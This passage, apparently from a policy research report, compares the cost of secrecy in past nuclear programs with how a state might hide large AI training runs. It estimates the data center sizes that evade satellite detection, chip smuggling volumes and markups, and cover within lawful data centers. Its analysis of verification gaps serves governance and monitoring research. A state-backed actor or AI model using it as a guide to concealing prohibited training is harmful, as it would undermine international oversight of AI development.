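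Hymans's most striking example is China, which was poor, isolated and in political turmoil. But General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the nuclear program, protected his experts and deferred to them, and they tested a bomb three years ahead of the original target date. Hymans thinks a merely competent manager would not have finished before the Cultural Revolution, which sent many scientists to work on farms.

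Hymans also argues that international controls cannot explain the slowdown, because they were feeble until the early 1990s, long after programs had slowed. This is a good argument against crediting inspectors but a weaker one against secrecy as a cause, because a government that overestimates the people watching it will still work to hide from them. Iraq went to the effort of copying power supplies when most of its suppliers were asking few questions. It was also hiding from Israel, whose air force was a more serious threat than any inspector.

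Two of the reviewers in the roundtable question the management theory. Matthew Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union and China built bombs quickly even though their political systems should have encouraged interference. The United States ran the fastest program but scores lower than South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Fuhrmann accepts that respect for scientists helps, but doubts that a country's institutions reliably predict it.

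Gaurav Kampani's objection bears more directly on Iraq. Saddam largely left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, but they still achieved little. Kampani blames their technical leader, Jaffar, who insisted on an unproven type of ion source, compartmentalized information and discouraged specialists from talking to one another. Iraq also lacked skilled workers and had a weak industrial base. Kampani adds that Iraq succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons under the same style of government. That may be because those weapons are easier to make, but the comparison suggests that bad government alone was not enough to cause the nuclear program's failure.

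Jaffar's compartments show why secrecy and mismanagement are hard to separate as explanations. The mistakes that came from dividing the work count toward the concealment premium if he did it to protect the secret, but toward mismanagement if he did it to keep control of his staff. He may well have had both motives. Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help raises the same problem, since he may have feared exposure or wanted independence.

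The two causes can also make each other worse. The Office of Technology Assessment thinks that nontechnical factors may matter more than technical ones, and it lists a government's ability to run complex projects and to keep state secrets as parts of the same nontechnical factor. A government that is good at one of these is likely to be good at the other. South Africa could divide its weapons work among small teams without losing track of it, but in Iraq the same practice made it easier for scientists to hide their failures from one another and from Saddam.

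Libya provides the clearest evidence for weak state capacity, because its ordinary projects failed too. Braut-Hegghammer writes that sand clogged the pipes of its Soviet-supplied research reactor because the staff could not filter the cooling water. Technicians left laboratory equipment in its boxes because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would break it. Telephones and photocopiers did not work, and scientists often failed to turn up. Libya had no need to hide a reactor the Soviet Union had sold it, so secrecy cannot explain these problems.

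At an event held by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Braut-Hegghammer gave another reason for both failures: neither Saddam nor Qadhafi made the bomb his top priority. This is more plausible for Libya than for Iraq, which employed thousands of scientists on its program. Still, Saddam invaded Kuwait before his scientists had produced a weapon, which Hymans takes as a sign that he had given up on them.

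Iraq's progress reports also suggest that engineering was a bigger problem than secrecy. Albright found that the worst problems at Tarmiya were unreliable ion sources and badly made parts for the vacuum chambers. *Uranium enrichment technologies* (Aalbergsjø, 2009) describes calutrons as a potentially slow but reliable option for a state that does not need to compete commercially, but Iraq's were slow and unreliable. Experienced foreigners might have fixed them sooner, so secrecy was partly to blame, but Iraq's factories would still have had to make the parts properly.

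Good engineers can matter more than a large staff. Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a small centrifuge plant, while Iraq's whole nuclear program employed about 27,000 people. In Iraq and Libya, weak management and engineering probably caused more of the waste than secrecy did. The programs in Israel, South Africa and Syria wasted much less.

### Ranges and confidence

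The table gives rough ranges for each main case. The ranges are judgments based on the comparisons above and in the earlier case histories, not statistical estimates.

| Program | Cost ratio | Delay due to secrecy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: underground reprocessing plant | Slightly above 1 | 0–2 years | Low on cost, moderate on delay |
| Iraq: calutrons | 1.15–1.7 | 1–6 years | Low |
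| Libya: purchased centrifuges | No meaningful figure | Unknown; buying secretly may have saved time | Very low |
| Iran: Fordow | Perhaps 1–1.5, excluding protection | 0–3 years | Very low |
| South Africa: enrichment and weapons | About 1 | Close to none | Moderate |
| Syria: reactor | Slightly above 1 | 0–2 years | Low on cost, moderate on delay |

For a state that would have used the same technology openly, the most defensible estimate is that a secret program cost between one and two times as much as an open one. Only Iraq's range is based on actual prices, and its largest item is still an assumption. A budget for the tunnels at Fordow or the underground plant at Dimona could considerably change the estimates for Iran's and Israel's programs.

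Much higher ratios are possible if secrecy forces a state to give up a better technology. For Iraq the ratio would then be at least 40, but the evidence that it could have used a better technology in 1981 is weak. The argument is even harder to make for a state that can build its own centrifuges today, since centrifuges are the most efficient enrichment method and also one of the easiest to hide.

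The delay estimates are less certain than the cost estimates, because each depends on a guess about how fast an open program would have moved. A delay of two years or less seems right for a competent state with a working design. A state that needs foreign teachers but refuses them could be delayed much longer.

Secrecy's effect on the risk of total loss is the hardest to estimate, and even its direction is unclear. Among the six main cases, only Syria lost its plant to an attack that followed directly from the plant's discovery. But attackers also bombed Osirak and Natanz, which were declared sites.

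## What the nuclear record predicts about hiding AI training

The nuclear cases suggest that a state trying to hide a large AI training run would keep the project smaller than it could afford, accept less efficient arrangements, depend on suppliers who could expose it, and use lawful activity as cover where possible. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 best supports the prediction about suppliers, because investigators have uncovered several large chip-smuggling schemes, though often after the chips had moved. The prediction about lawful cover also holds, at least until somebody inspects data centers. The predictions about size and efficiency rest mostly on estimates, because no hidden training run has been documented well enough to test them.

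### Why training runs are conspicuous

To train a large AI model, a developer splits the calculation among thousands of specialized chips, which must keep exchanging results. Rahman (2026) explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers prefer to put these chips in one place, where fast connections link them and the same staff can repair them all.

Such a site needs a lot of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about 130 MW, roughly three-quarters of what the substation at Iraq's Tarmiya plant could supply. Researchers use the H100 as a standard unit, so one "H100-equivalent" is the computing capacity of one such chip, whatever hardware provides it.

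Most rules define a large training run by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who exceed 10^26. Neither law forbids large runs, and international limits exist only as proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals that set a strict ceiling, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

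The ceiling determines how large a facility a cheater would need. If each chip runs at 40% of its rated speed, a site with 10,000 H100s reaches 10^24 FLOP in about three days, 10^25 in a month and 10^26 in less than ten months, but takes eight years to reach 10^27. A hidden site of that size would be a serious problem under the strictest proposed ceiling but would hardly matter under the loosest.

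No international limit on AI training is in force, so nobody has had to hide a training run to evade one. The closest test is the smuggling of AI chips to China, which violates American export controls. The smuggling is evidence of how well buyers can hide chip purchases, not of how well they could hide the chips' use.

### How small a site must be to stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that open-source methods, mainly satellite images checked against permits and company documents, can still find most AI facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 10 MW. Below that size the methods work much less well, because the cooling equipment starts to look like that of a hospital or a hotel.

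| H100-equivalents | Steady power | Data centers worldwide above that power | Detectability if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | No estimate | Detectable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | No distinctive outward sign |

The evidence for the 10 MW boundary is thin. It comes from a single analysis where a computer program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

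These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. With concealment, they write, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Rahman is more confident, writing that the largest data centers are impossible to hide because of their power use and physical size.

The nuclear record supports the more cautious view. American analysts found Syria's reactor building in satellite images but could not tell what it was, and North Korea installed 2,000 centrifuges in a building that outsiders already knew about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the visible features of AI data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, such as substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers, but warns that smaller ones may occupy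 existing buildings and lack these signs.

A 10 MW AI site's power use is closer to a calutron plant's than to a centrifuge plant's. A large AI project is therefore harder to hide than a small centrifuge plant.

But that disadvantage is shrinking. Scher and Thiergart report that AI chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues for five years, a 10 MW site will hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Even if satellites found the same buildings as before, each one they missed could do about ten times as much computing.

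Counting chips also limits how much a state could hide. Researchers using public sources have located only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but they have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million, or about 5% of the total, unaccounted for. That is close to the 4% uncertainty that the National Academies panel expected even after a thorough audit of highly enriched uranium. The similarity is partly a coincidence, and a missing owner in a database is much weaker evidence of cheating than a gap in an inspector's accounts.

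A hidden project would therefore probably have only a small share of the world's chips. It could still be large, since a million H100-equivalents is more than some leading AI companies had at the end of 2025.

### The cost of working inefficiently

A state that fears detection could spread its chips across many sites. Rahman estimates that dispersed training can cost about three times as much as training at one site, and that the penalty grows with scale.

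Iraq similarly gave up efficiency by choosing calutrons, though its penalty was far larger. Inefficient methods also need more of something that outsiders can watch. Calutrons needed more electricity than centrifuges, and dispersed training needs more chips, which is why Rahman considers chip tracking one of the most effective countermeasures.

Not every hidden project would incur this penalty. A state confident that it could disguise one large facility would keep most of the efficiency and accept a higher risk of discovery. But disguise can be expensive too. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, concluded that hiding a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea would bring "large cost and schedule penalties."

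Buying chips in secret adds a cost that researchers can observe. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one reported case, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million. These ratios are close to the estimate above that secret nuclear programs probably cost one to two times as much as open ones.

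But as with Iraq's calutrons, the markup is only partly a cost of secrecy. Chinese companies pay it because the United States will not let them buy the chips openly, and Epoch AI notes that reselling the chips inside China is legal. A state that diverted chips it already owned, or made its own, would pay no markup. If a project bought smuggled chips and also dispersed them, and chips were its main expense, the two penalties together would multiply its costs by about 4.5 to 6.

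Secret buyers may also lose the manufacturer's help. Nvidia told Axios that it provides no service or support for diverted systems (*AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, 2026). Iraq's and Iran's engineers had the same problem when they worked without their machines' designers. But Nvidia has a reason to make smuggled chips sound like a bad purchase, and customers who pay twice the normal price presumably expect to get the chips working.

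So hiding AI training would probably make it less efficient, as the nuclear record predicts. The size of the loss is much less certain, because the threefold figure is a modeled estimate that depends on the project being dispersed.

### Smugglers and their suppliers

A state can get the best AI chips from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three companies make the memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. They consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today. By contrast, Kemp argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help.

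Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about 3% of the world's stock, a third of China's AI computing capacity, and roughly what the American company xAI had at the time.

The group made the estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to lawful buyers, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it estimated how many dealers sold banned chips in China and how many chips each sold, which gave 700,000. The similar results are reassuring, but both ranges are wide, and some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence.

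The weakest assumption is that investigators detect about a quarter of the diverted chips. Epoch AI based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The rate is hard to estimate because, as with secret nuclear programs, nobody can count the cases that stayed secret.

Smuggling on this scale involves many people, any of whom can leave evidence. Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing capacity in the known allegations. In one, prosecutors charged employees of the American server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through another company, though the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. In the other, journalists reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had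 counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

The Megaspeed case remains unproven. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified on December 3 that the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that Nvidia had deployed technology to help detect smuggling but that no company could stop it alone.

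Other cases, like those of the Khan network, involved false paperwork, intermediaries and payments that investigators could trace. The Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The participants gave false descriptions of the goods and their recipients, but more than $50 million in wire transfers came from China.

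Sellers can also stop a purchase. In a separate case, the Justice Department says a buyer ordered servers in October 2023 on behalf of a company in Thailand. The seller noticed oddities in the correspondence, the chipmaker could not verify who would use 600 of the servers, and the sale fell through. In April 2024, the same buyer allegedly tried again in the name of a different Thai company.

Large orders attract more scrutiny, but scrutiny does not always stop them. Epoch AI describes a $120 million order large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Epoch still counts those chips as diverted, and its database leaves out attempts known to have failed.

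Trade records have so far revealed only a small part of the traffic. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organization that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or about 0.5% of the value alleged in the Supermicro case alone.

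Supply chains for smuggled chips do get exposed, as the nuclear record predicts, but often too late to stop delivery. Epoch AI explains that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. British and American agencies similarly knew about Khan's sales to Libya for years before they stopped a ship. A limit on AI training would be harder to protect by exposing supply chains, because delivered chips can be used before anyone finds them.

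### Cover inside lawful data centers

A state might not need a hidden site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes finding undeclared data centers from checking that known ones are doing only what their owners say. A prohibited training run in a known data center would need no disguised building or unexplained electricity, and it could use the site's ordinary staff and suppliers.

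South Africa's openly announced enrichment plant had the same advantage, because outsiders could not see how highly it enriched uranium. A satellite image of a data center likewise cannot show which calculations the chips are performing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, skeptics of satellite monitoring also argue that images reveal little about the type and number of chips inside.

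A Chinese developer can also use restricted chips without importing them. Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing capacity in other countries, subject to rules on who uses it and for what. It left this capacity out of its smuggling estimate. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that American lawmakers have raised concerns about such remote access. These rentals show how much computing a state could use without smuggling chips or constructing a secret building, though a lawful rental is not itself a hidden training run.

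Inspectors could take away much of this cover. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify how a data center uses its chips. Three use technology, such as security features in the chips or devices that monitor the connections between them. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work. The technical methods will probably be possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress, but the other three need relatively little preparation.

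Employees, agents and exiles exposed more nuclear programs than sensors did, so it is encouraging that human sources are also the method most ready to use on AI. Scher and Thiergart rate them as highly feasible and think governments could have them in place within a year. But nobody knows how many people a hidden AI project would need or how loyal they would be. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because only the chips and data centers leave much of a physical trace and research needs relatively few chips.

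Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known data centers than about hidden ones. If inspectors could not tell what the chips at a known site were doing, they could have the site shut down as a last resort, which is impossible with a site nobody has found.

Good monitoring of known data centers would therefore push cheaters toward hidden sites, as nuclear safeguards did. A state would then have to hide its buildings as well as its calculations, and the disadvantages of small size and inefficiency would matter more. Governments are not ready to search for such buildings. IFP, an American think tank, still lists monitoring by intelligence agencies as something governments should develop.

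### A worked example from AI 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of new chip supplies, locate the existing chips and move them to data centers that both sides can audit.

The group estimated with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States carried out its side competently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, uses a round figure of 1.5% for the chips that neither side could locate. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, say that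 about 99% of the relevant capacity is in large data centers that governments could declare.

The estimate looks optimistic compared with past smuggling. Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled through 2025 is equivalent to about 1.3% to 7% of the world's stock, and the low end of that is near the top of the range for the proposed deal. Joint control of chip sales would be much stricter than today's export controls, which may justify the difference, but no government has tried it. The world's stock is also growing quickly. In the scenario, it reaches about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and the 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025 would be 0.3% of that.

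About half of the 200 million go to AI research done in the open, and in one branch of the scenario a hidden Chinese project has 500,000. The table compares that project and both ends of the group's range with the open research effort. The last column applies the threefold penalty for dispersed training.

| Case | Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of the 100 million used openly for research | Share after a threefold penalty |
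|---|---|---|---|
| Low end (0.1% of world capacity) | 200,000 | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| Scenario | 500,000 | 0.5% | 0.17% |
| High end (1.4% of world capacity) | 2.8 million | 2.8% | 0.9% |

The penalty could be more than threefold, since it grows with scale and this project is very large. It could be close to zero if China managed to hide the chips in a few big facilities.

The group calculates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that with so little computing power, a state using the unlocated chips would need more than a decade to develop AI powerful enough to give it a decisive advantage. Some readers have questioned this, because under the plan all AI research is public and the hidden project could copy every new idea. The group answers that progress depends heavily on computing power. The plan also relies on more chips rather than better algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to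 secret projects.

A small share can still be enough for a dangerous capability. Even after the threefold penalty, the project would have the equivalent of about 167,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they would pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in less than three weeks. The 0.17% figure is reassuring only while the open projects keep advancing. If an agreement froze them, even a slow hidden project would eventually overtake them.

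A project that takes more than a decade also has to stay secret that whole time. Nobody knows the yearly risk of discovery for a hidden AI project, but inefficiency would raise the total risk by making the project take longer.

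## Where the comparison between nuclear programs and AI fails

The nuclear record probably understates how much secrecy would hurt an AI project that has to keep up with its rivals, and probably overstates the harm to one that only has to reach a set level of ability. Other differences would also reduce the harm in some ways and increase it in others. A state can explain buying AI chips much more easily than buying centrifuges, and it can copy a trained model at almost no cost, but the chips come from far fewer factories than centrifuges do.

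### Fixed and moving targets

Producing 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium took a little under 5,000 separative work units in 1945 and takes the same today. A bomb that is finished late also keeps most of its value. Allison and Herzog describe the aim of a government hiding a weapons program as a *fait accompli*, an arsenal that already exists by the time other governments can react. A government that needs two extra years can still build that arsenal if nobody stops it first.

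An AI project that wants to match the leading companies must keep up with rapid growth in "effective compute," which is computing power adjusted for how well algorithms use it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates this growth by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment in hardware and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives yearly growth of about 5-fold for the computation used in the largest training runs and 2- to 6-fold for algorithmic efficiency, which together imply 10- to 30-fold growth a year.

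If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a project two years behind has a hundredth of its rivals'. Higher costs do much less damage. A state with a fixed budget that pays double for computing gets half as much, which sets it back less than four months. Even the threefold penalty for dispersed training sets a project back only about six months. A hidden project could fall behind more slowly by copying published algorithms, but without more chips it would still lose ground by a factor of almost four each year.

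Some AI goals are fixed, however. A government might want a model that finds software flaws as well as today's best one, regardless of what its rivals have by then. Waiting makes that goal easier to reach, because better algorithms reduce the computation required. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

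The table starts from a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could finish in just under ten months. It shows how many H100s a later run would need to match the result in the same time.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10,000 | 3,300 | 1,100 | 370 |
| 6-fold | 10,000 | 1,700 | 280 | 46 |
| 60-fold | 10,000 | 170 | 3 | Less than 1 |

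Even at the slowest rate of improvement, the project would shrink within two years from a site that analysts would probably find to one that looks like many other commercial buildings. Enrichment never improved that fast. Switching from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges cut the electricity per SWU by a factor of 12 to 25, but the change took decades. A threefold yearly gain produces a reduction that large in less than three years.

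The bottom row is hard to believe. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured progress comes from larger computing budgets, because some innovations help large training runs more than small ones. A hidden project with few chips might therefore get only part of the benefit. The rate of progress is also hard to measure, though there is much less doubt that progress is happening. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much ability improves each year for a fixed amount of training computation, and its results range from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its own scale.

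If an agreement halted open development, a secret program would only have to match a fixed level of capability, so cheating would become easier over time. Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict some AI research if they wanted a halt to last more than a few months. But a small laboratory can do a lot of that research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an earlier analysis by Barnett, which found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Testing whether an idea still works at full scale takes far more chips, which would make the laboratory easier to detect.

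### What a year of delay costs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, models the finances of a 100 MW American data center over twelve years. It estimates that each year of delay costs the data center about $550 million, or 5.5% of its total value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, about $441 million. Delay is expensive because revenue arrives later and money already committed earns nothing in the meantime. A company that trains its own models also loses the improvements it could have made during the delay.

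On these figures, a two-year delay would reduce the project's value by about 11%, a serious but bearable loss for a business. Two years is roughly the most that secrecy seems to have delayed a competent nuclear program with a working design.

Delay could affect a government very differently from a company. The commercial site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, but a year's delay costs it only about a quarter of a year's revenue because most of the sales still happen later. A secret training site has no customers, so it has no sales to postpone. A government in a race may never recover the place it loses, while one with a fixed goal might save money by waiting. The commercial estimate falls somewhere between these two cases and is not a good guide to either.

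Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and trust the trends more than any single figure. They note that 100 MW is no longer large enough for frontier training. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a hidden site that matched the record when completed would have about a tenth of the capacity of the new record two years later.

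*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that if the United States gathered its companies' computing power into one national project, that project would have four to five times as much as the largest project would otherwise have, which would bring future training runs forward by about a year. If secrecy delayed the project by a year, it would lose that whole advantage. The project would also be practically impossible to hide, because the hypothetical 2027 cluster would draw 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average.

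### Chips compared with centrifuges

A company or government rarely has to explain why it owns AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so most chips were in use elsewhere. The parts of Iraq's calutrons were mostly ordinary goods too, but the assembled machines were hard to explain as anything except enrichment equipment. AI chips remain useful for other work after installation, so a state that abandons a hidden training run can rent them out or sell them. Iraq could recover very little of what it had spent on Tarmiya.

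*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI clusters between two older verification problems. Missile silos are large and easy to recognize, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A training cluster is a large industrial site, but it may serve commercial customers, researchers and the military at once. Inspectors with enough access to find a prohibited run could also learn how a company trains its models or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. Governments may therefore refuse the access inspectors need to detect cheating.

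Obsolescence makes a long AI project harder to hide. Owners replace chips and servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, while weapons-grade uranium keeps almost indefinitely. A ten-year secret project on that schedule would replace its equipment one to three times, and each round of buying would give suppliers and investigators another chance to notice. The project could keep its old chips, but it would fall behind those that bought new ones. Berg and Ho assume that the computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold each year, or 3.7-fold over five years. Falling behind would matter much less to a project with a fixed goal.

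Chips also give off nothing that would identify a training run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that chips are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot pick them up. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Researchers have built software that recognizes training with 95% accuracy from power, network and chip data, but only where the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

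Baker likewise finds no obvious AI counterpart to the particles that enrichment leaves behind. This probably matters more for proving what happened at a site than for finding it, because particles did not provide the first clue in any of the nuclear cases. Remodeling the Kalaye workshop did not remove all the enriched uranium, but a data center operator could erase the records of a training run and leave no physical residue.

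The strongest difference that makes AI training harder to hide is that few companies can make the chips. Khan's network could spread its work over thirteen countries, but a buyer of AI chips depends largely on TSMC for both the processors and the specialized packaging that joins them to their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new chip from the factory and, in the worst case, stop production. A state planning a hidden project would have to obtain its chips before such tracking began or divert them afterward. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips if they expected a ban.

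The advantage of concentrated chipmaking may not last. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in important areas and another that its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Monitoring features for chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then a determined state might have suppliers that no foreign government could inspect. But Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature, so the concentration could last longer than the more pessimistic forecasts.

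### Copying the finished model

A state that has made enough uranium for one bomb must make the same amount again for a second. A finished AI model is a file that can be copied, and the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett. Training a leading model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run a copy.

Because a trained model can be copied, a hidden AI project needs a large site for a shorter period. If Israel had bombed Syria's reactor after Syria had extracted some plutonium, Syria might have kept enough for a weapon but could not have made more. If an air strike destroyed a data center the day after training ended, the state could run a copy of the model elsewhere and use it to help build a successor. Daley concludes that detection after someone has copied a model provides information but no warning.

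AI disarmament would also be much harder to verify than nuclear disarmament was in South Africa or Libya, where inspectors had physical material and equipment to check. Barnett argues that a state could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still have no way to prove it. He works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted an agreement to halt advanced AI development, but his argument doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are.

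Stealing a model is another way to avoid training one in secret. Libya obtained nearly all the drawings for a warhead but was still years from a bomb because it lacked the uranium, whereas a thief who copies a model has the finished product. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls the speed of diffusion the key difference from nuclear technology, since models spread cheaply once their developers release them. A state that could steal or download a good enough model would have little reason to train one in secret. Ansari adds that the size of leading models may make theft somewhat easier to notice.

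A government may have to use its AI model to benefit from it, and using it could reveal that it exists. Israel, by contrast, has deterred its enemies for decades without testing or openly acknowledging a bomb. A secret model that ran cyberattacks or designed new weapons would produce results that outsiders might notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes testing known developers' models for unexplained gains in ability, which could expose prohibited research. But outsiders could not run such tests on a model they had never seen, and a careful government could limit its model to internal planning and research. There is no known case to show whether using a secret model would reveal it, so this is one of the weakest pieces of evidence in the comparison.

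### Companies, experts and missing inspectors

All the hidden bomb programs described above belonged to states. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers three kinds of possible cheaters: governments with secret data centers, established AI companies, and independent researchers with few resources. Companies already have the chips and skills, but they cannot classify their work as a state secret, and their employees can quit and talk. The paper gives a speculative estimate that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level if governments made it illegal. If this is even roughly right, governments would be the main concern, as they were with nuclear weapons.

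A government would still have to recruit people whose absence others might notice. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the knowledge to contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips, while other estimates reach tens of thousands. Barnett thinks the small number of such people could make it difficult to hire top researchers in secret. Iraq could train its own engineers for years out of public view, but a secret AI project that had to move quickly would need people whom the leading companies already know. AI systems are taking over more of this research, though, and a project that relied on them would have fewer employees who could reveal it.

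International rules on AI are far less developed than nuclear safeguards. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international AI agency and a treaty on advanced chips, but describes the American export controls of October 2022 as only the beginnings of such a system. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. Independent researchers could soon build a public database of AI developments, but no central body has the power to require lists of the hardware in each data center.

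If governments did reach an agreement, the first inspectors would have no long history of declarations to check against. They might also get less access than they needed. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

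### The dispute over the analogy

Many writers reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons outright. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the comparison and summarizes the main objections to it. AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies lead its development, and software is hard to detect and changes quickly. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about nuclear weapons.

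Most of these objections concern whether an international AI agency could work like the IAEA, and bear less directly on the concealment premium. The strongest objection to reusing the nuclear estimates is the one about speed, because a two-year delay made little difference to Israel's bomb but could ruin an AI project that needed to stay at the frontier.

Others draw on the analogy mainly for the idea of controlling a scarce physical input. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares controls on AI chips to the export controls that limit the spread of fissile material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares computing power to uranium. As Hatz notes, both papers acknowledge that chips are harder to detect and that the release of a trained model has no nuclear equivalent.

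A third group uses the comparison only as a method. Daley calls it "methodological, not strategic," because nuclear rivals could accept parity, while a country that expected a lasting monopoly on advanced AI would have little reason to accept limits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls the usefulness of the IAEA comparison "functional and institutional, not literal." Hatz argues that the differences can also be instructive, because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

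Baker is more optimistic that practical lessons carry over to AI. Nuclear inspectors started with research reactors, expanded to all declared plants and only later searched for secret ones. Baker thinks AI inspections could grow in the same way if researchers first found acceptable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. That is plausible for large data centers, but nuclear inspectors had decades to improve, while the computing a cheater needs for a fixed goal could fall sharply in two or three years.

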